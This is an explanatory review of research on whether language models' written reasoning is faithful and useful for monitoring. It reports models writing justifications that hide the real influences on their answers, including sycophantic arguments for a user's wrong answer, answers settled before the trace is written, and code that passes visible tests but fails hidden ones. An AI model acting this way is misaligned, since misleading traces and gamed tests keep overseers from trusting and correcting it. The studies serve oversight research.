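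Their evidence shows that a trace can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint, but not that the trace is an honest account. If a user suggests B and the model writes a false argument for B, the argument may fully determine the answer without showing why the model made it. Gupta and colleagues searched 109 cases in which Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models had reasoned about a knowledge question and then given the user's wrong answer, and found traces of this kind. None of the stored traces mentioned the suggestion, although nine were cut off before the end. Feng and colleagues found that when reasoning moved a model further toward a suggested answer, the trace often contained calculation errors or invented facts that supported it. When reasoning moved the model away from the suggestion, the model rarely wrote that the suggestion was wrong.

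Hint tests also examine only influences that a researcher has planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without any hint, by asking the same question in two directions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and write a separate justification for each answer.

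## What the weight says about whether reasoning controls behavior

A high weight on written reasoning doesn't settle whether the reasoning controls what a model does, because "control" can mean four things that need separate tests. It can mean that the reasoning can change the answer, that the model can't reach the answer without it, that the model follows it over conflicting evidence, or that it describes the real reasons for the answer.

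### Four claims and their tests

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide on refunds. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and a customer has a receipt from 20 days ago. The model writes that 20 days is within the limit and approves the refund. The table shows invented results that researchers might find if they tested each claim.

| Claim | Test | Result | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace can change the answer | Insert a trace that misreads the receipt as 40 days old | Approvals fall from 98% to 70% | Yes |
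| The answer needs the trace | Ask for a decision without a trace | 97% approvals | No |
| The trace wins against other evidence | Count which source the model follows when they conflict | Receipt 70%, trace 30% | No |
| The trace states the real reasons | Make the customer's message rude and keep the receipt the same | Approvals fall to 75%, and the traces say the receipt is unclear | No |

On another task, the same model might need its trace. It might add up 30 invoices correctly 20% of the time without a trace and 95% of the time with one. But if the file also states a total, the model might give that total whenever it differs from the one in the trace. The model would then need the trace to add the invoices reliably, but would still give it less weight than the stated total.

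A weight is direct evidence for only two of the claims. If it is above zero, the trace can change the answer, and if it is above one half, the answer usually follows the trace when other evidence disagrees. It doesn't show that the answer needs the trace, since models in the tests on documents often followed traces that had barely improved their accuracy. It also doesn't show that the trace states the real reasons. That claim is the hardest to establish, because a test can reveal an influence that the trace leaves out but can't prove that there are no others.

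### When the model settles on its answer

A model can give its written reasoning a high weight even if that reasoning doesn't determine its answers in ordinary use. The model may settle on an answer first, write reasoning that supports it, and then copy the conclusion from that reasoning. If researchers insert reasoning with a different conclusion, the model copies that conclusion instead.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions of this kind in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the text had settled on.

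On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1 but still differed noticeably for gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b may have settled on some of its answers early even on the hard questions.

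On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order," the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer was above 90% before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

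Part of the delay in the text comes from the setup of the comparison. Gemini was allowed to decline to name an answer so that it wouldn't solve the question itself, so a trace that weighs every option before choosing one will always seem late. The model also won't necessarily use the answer that a probe can read. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. The model then identified the version in the question as Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

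Expressions of doubt in the traces seem to have mostly reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were about half as common per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout. But their timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe's prediction had shifted, while gpt-oss-120b tended to reconsider before. These patterns also depended heavily on how many steps apart the two events could be and still count as close together.

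In arithmetic that requires several steps, models seem to work out the answer as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained probes to read each variable's value at every position and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its reasoning, the best probe for A was right only 18% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The best probe for B, which takes one step to calculate, was right about half the time. Once the model was writing its reasoning, probes could read both values almost perfectly. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

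Kudo and colleagues then tested whether the answer depended on the trace. They ran a second problem with different numbers, copied parts of its activations into the run on the first, and checked whether the model gave the second problem's answer. Copying activations from the trace could change the answer, but copying them from the problem statement had little effect. The most recent relevant steps mattered most. The model still had to calculate rather than just repeat a stated conclusion, since after "A = 1 + 5" it had to work out 6.

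The experiment all but forced the models to use the trace, because the problems required several steps and three worked examples showed exactly how to write them. Kudo and colleagues point out that earlier studies found predetermined answers on questions that models could answer from factual or commonsense knowledge. Together with the difference between MMLU and GPQA, this suggests that reasoning decides the answer mainly when the model can't reach the answer without it.

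### When a model should overrule its trace

A low weight doesn't show that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the model may have good reason to reject it. In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist illustrates this with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks someone which language people speak most in Paris. A machine then takes over the person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and switches off just before they name the language. The person can either correctly answer "French" or stay consistent with the false statement by answering "Italian." In a test that plants errors in a model's written reasoning, "French" would count as unfaithful.

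The ideal observer would also say "French," since a planted statement that is right only half the time should get no weight. A model with more knowledge can overrule more errors, which fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a larger model relied less on its traces. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether the pattern holds in other model families. As the title suggests, a measure of how much answers depend on traces may partly reflect the model's accuracy.

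Many tests, not only those that plant errors, treat a trace as faithful if the answer depends only on the trace. nostalgebraist argues that a truthful trace doesn't need this property. A model might work out an easy answer internally, then report the same calculation in both the trace and the answer. Deleting the trace would not change the answer, even though everything in the trace was true. The property also doesn't guarantee a truthful trace, because an answer can depend on a trace in a way that its words don't suggest.

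This is a good reason not to treat every rejected trace as a failure, but it covers only errors the model can detect. It leaves open what a model should do with a coherent trace from an outdated document when nobody has mentioned the change. Overruling a trace can also mislead a reader. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, models sometimes carried an inserted error through to a wrong conclusion and then gave the correct answer, so someone who read only the trace would have expected the wrong one. A better test would also record whether the output mentions the correction.

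### Whether individual steps matter

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on each individual step of the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence from a trace, sent the rest to the model in a new request with the original question, and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 16 models on standard benchmarks and four of them on invented tasks with 100 examples each. The table shows the share of steps whose removal changed the answer on the invented tasks.

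| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Review with conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Classification by three features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

On reviews with conflicting cues, such as praise for a film's story and criticism of its acting, removing a reasoning step changed the answer in 28 to 35% of cases for three of the models. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues make such models use their reasoning. This fits DeepSeek and Claude, but gpt-oss-120b depended more on its steps in two other tasks. The difference from reviews with only one cue also has a simple explanation. When there is only one cue, each step tends to repeat it, so removing one step loses nothing, but when two cues nearly balance, removing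 the sentence about one of them can tip the result.

A low figure may therefore mean that the information was available elsewhere. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out for GPT-5.4, which changed its answer after only 0.1% of step removals on film reviews. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing a step can change at most 1/*k* of its answers, so GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes. But under their formula, 1,000 is the maximum. Two routes are enough to reduce the figure to zero, and the review itself, which stayed in the prompt, provides one.

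A model can also need its trace without needing any particular sentence in it. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, but removing a step changed only 4% of its answers. Later steps in arithmetic often repeat earlier results, so a model can lose one sentence and still have the numbers it needs.

The highest figures in the study are doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of removals on film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to reinforcement learning. But when o4-mini saw a review with only one of its reasoning steps, it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Guessing between positive and negative would match about half the time, so most of these requests probably returned no usable answer. MiniMax-M2.5 may have had the same problem on the invented reviews, since it scored 0 to 1% when asked to classify film reviews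 directly.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had the model continue from each point in a trace 50 times, instead of deleting a sentence from a finished trace, and recorded how often it reached the original answer. A step's importance is the change in this rate when the step is added. They counted a step as consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

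In mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps by Qwen3-1.7B met this standard with its thinking mode off, and even fewer did with it on. Consequential steps were also hard to identify by reading. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this didn't change its chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94% because those coordinates had the wrong sign.

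Other language models were poor at finding the consequential steps, even after Du and colleagues trained them for the task. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked as most important, 55 to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, close to the most that measurement noise allowed. In responses with correct answers, only 8 to 16% were. Consequential steps may be easier to find in responses with wrong answers partly because the decisive step is often the one where the model states its answer.

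A step with no measured importance may still be necessary. In the earlier pencil problem, a model that can multiply will write "3 × 12 = 36" in nearly every continuation, so adding that step doesn't change its chance of success, even though it can't solve the problem without the multiplication. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. With thinking mode on, the share of responses in which the model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. But every continuation from the first step included new reasoning, so the increase may only mean that the model reasons more reliably.

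Their method also shows that a suggestion in the prompt can reduce how much the reasoning affects the answer. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue that favored the side most readers had rejected. Without the cue, 58% of its reasoning traces had at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The final answer was usually predictable from the start.

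### What training changes

Developers often train reasoning models with outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct. This training does not directly reward a model for using its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of such training on Qwen2.5-3B across 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks.

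They cut each trace after every token and calculated the probability that the model would give its final answer at that point. Causal importance is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full trace, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, the score is zero. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.27 bits. To measure sufficiency, they removed any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, then checked how often another model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together.

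After training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Yu and colleagues also trained versions that answered directly, to test whether the models needed their traces. On tasks where both scores ended up low, the direct versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the versions that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards therefore seem to have preserved reasoning on the tasks where it improved accuracy and left mostly unused text on the rest.

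The researchers chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had the model imitate reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini before the reward training. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to reason. With 64 examples, causal importance at the end of training rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also improved. Adding either score to the reward also raised both scores and kept accuracy about the same.

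These were small models with no previous training in reasoning at length, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. A high causal importance score also doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because the score rises when the answer becomes predictable late in the trace, even if the model just copies a conclusion from the last line. Evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Basu and Chakraborty credit it with making reasoning steps matter, but they also cite a study by Han and colleagues in which standard outcome rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

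Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to write traces that say more about their outputs. For each prompt, the model writes several traces and an output after each one. The reward compares an output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces:

reward = log p(output | prompt, own trace) − log (average of p(output | prompt, trace) over all traces)

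The researchers also divide the reward by the output's length, and training concentrates on the least informative traces. Suppose the model writes four traces, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero, because the trace adds no information about the output beyond what the prompt provides.

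The method also penalizes changes in how the model answers after a given trace. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by giving traces new meanings that no reader would understand. With the penalty, training should mostly change which traces the model writes, not how much weight it gives them. The researchers checked this with a crossed design on a model that often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Training raised its share of correct programs from 11% to 49%. Nearly all of this gain came from new traces that the original model would also have turned into correct code.

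The training made outputs easier to predict. Anwar and colleagues had two other models read partial traces from a 7-billion-parameter model and predict whether its response would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, average accuracy across safe and unsafe responses rose from 61% to 70% for one predicting model and from 64% to 75% for the other. Accuracy also improved on two similar benchmarks.

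The evidence that traces became more important to the answer is weaker. Using Du and colleagues' method, the researchers found at least one consequential step in 41.9% of gpt-oss-120b's traces on GPQA-Diamond before training and 45.5% after. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the average trace grew from 71 to 115 sentences, so it had more chances to contain such a step. When gpt-oss-20b judged personal disputes with a cue in the prompt, the share of traces with such a step rose from 24% to 32%, but the traces became more than twice as long and consequential steps made up a smaller proportion of them.

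### What an overseer can learn from a trace

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behavior from observable evidence, such as its trace. This is a more modest goal than a complete account of the model's reasons. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organization METR argues that developers should ask whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR's experiments suggest that traces might contain enough.

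A trace can have a high weight and still be of little use to an overseer. Suppose a model writes a program, and the overseer wants to know whether it is safe. The trace may determine the names of the variables and the order of the functions but say nothing about safety. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this as a sum:

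information about the output = information about the property of interest + information about everything else

Each term is the information that the trace adds to the prompt. If the trace contains no information about the output, the first term on the right is zero, and the overseer gains nothing by reading the trace. But that term can also be zero when the trace contains a lot of information about the output. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

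A trace can also be useful when it has no effect on the answer. A model might decide to refuse a request before it writes anything, then write at the start of its trace that it will refuse. Deleting the trace wouldn't change the response, but an overseer who read it would know to expect a refusal. In the refund example, by contrast, an overseer could predict most decisions from the traces and never learn that rude customers get fewer refunds.

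For oversight, whether a model needs its written reasoning matters more than how much weight it gives that reasoning. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the information that determines the output has to pass through the trace. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues showing that monitoring is easier on such tasks. But the model's need for the trace guarantees only that the trace contains some information about the output, which may not be the information the overseer wants.

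This advantage may shrink as models improve. Boppana and colleagues tried to predict DeepSeek-R1 models' final answers to MMLU questions from the start of the trace, and their predictions were generally more accurate for larger models. Near the beginning, they could already predict the full-size model's answers with high accuracy, while their predictions for the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance. A more capable model can use what it already knows to answer a question that once required written reasoning, even if it still writes a long trace.

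In 2025, Tomek Korbak and co-authors described monitoring through traces as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Training a model to write less can make its traces less informative. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-120b for shorter reasoning, the average rating of its GPQA-Diamond traces for completeness and clarity fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their training for informative traces recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

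Overseers can also read activations. In the tests on harmful requests, a probe predicted safety more accurately than either of the models that read the text, on all three benchmarks, before and after training. On HarmBench it was 71% accurate before training and 80% after. The traces may have lacked some of the relevant information, or the two text-reading models may have missed some that was there, since the researchers only prompted them but trained the probe on examples with known outcomes.
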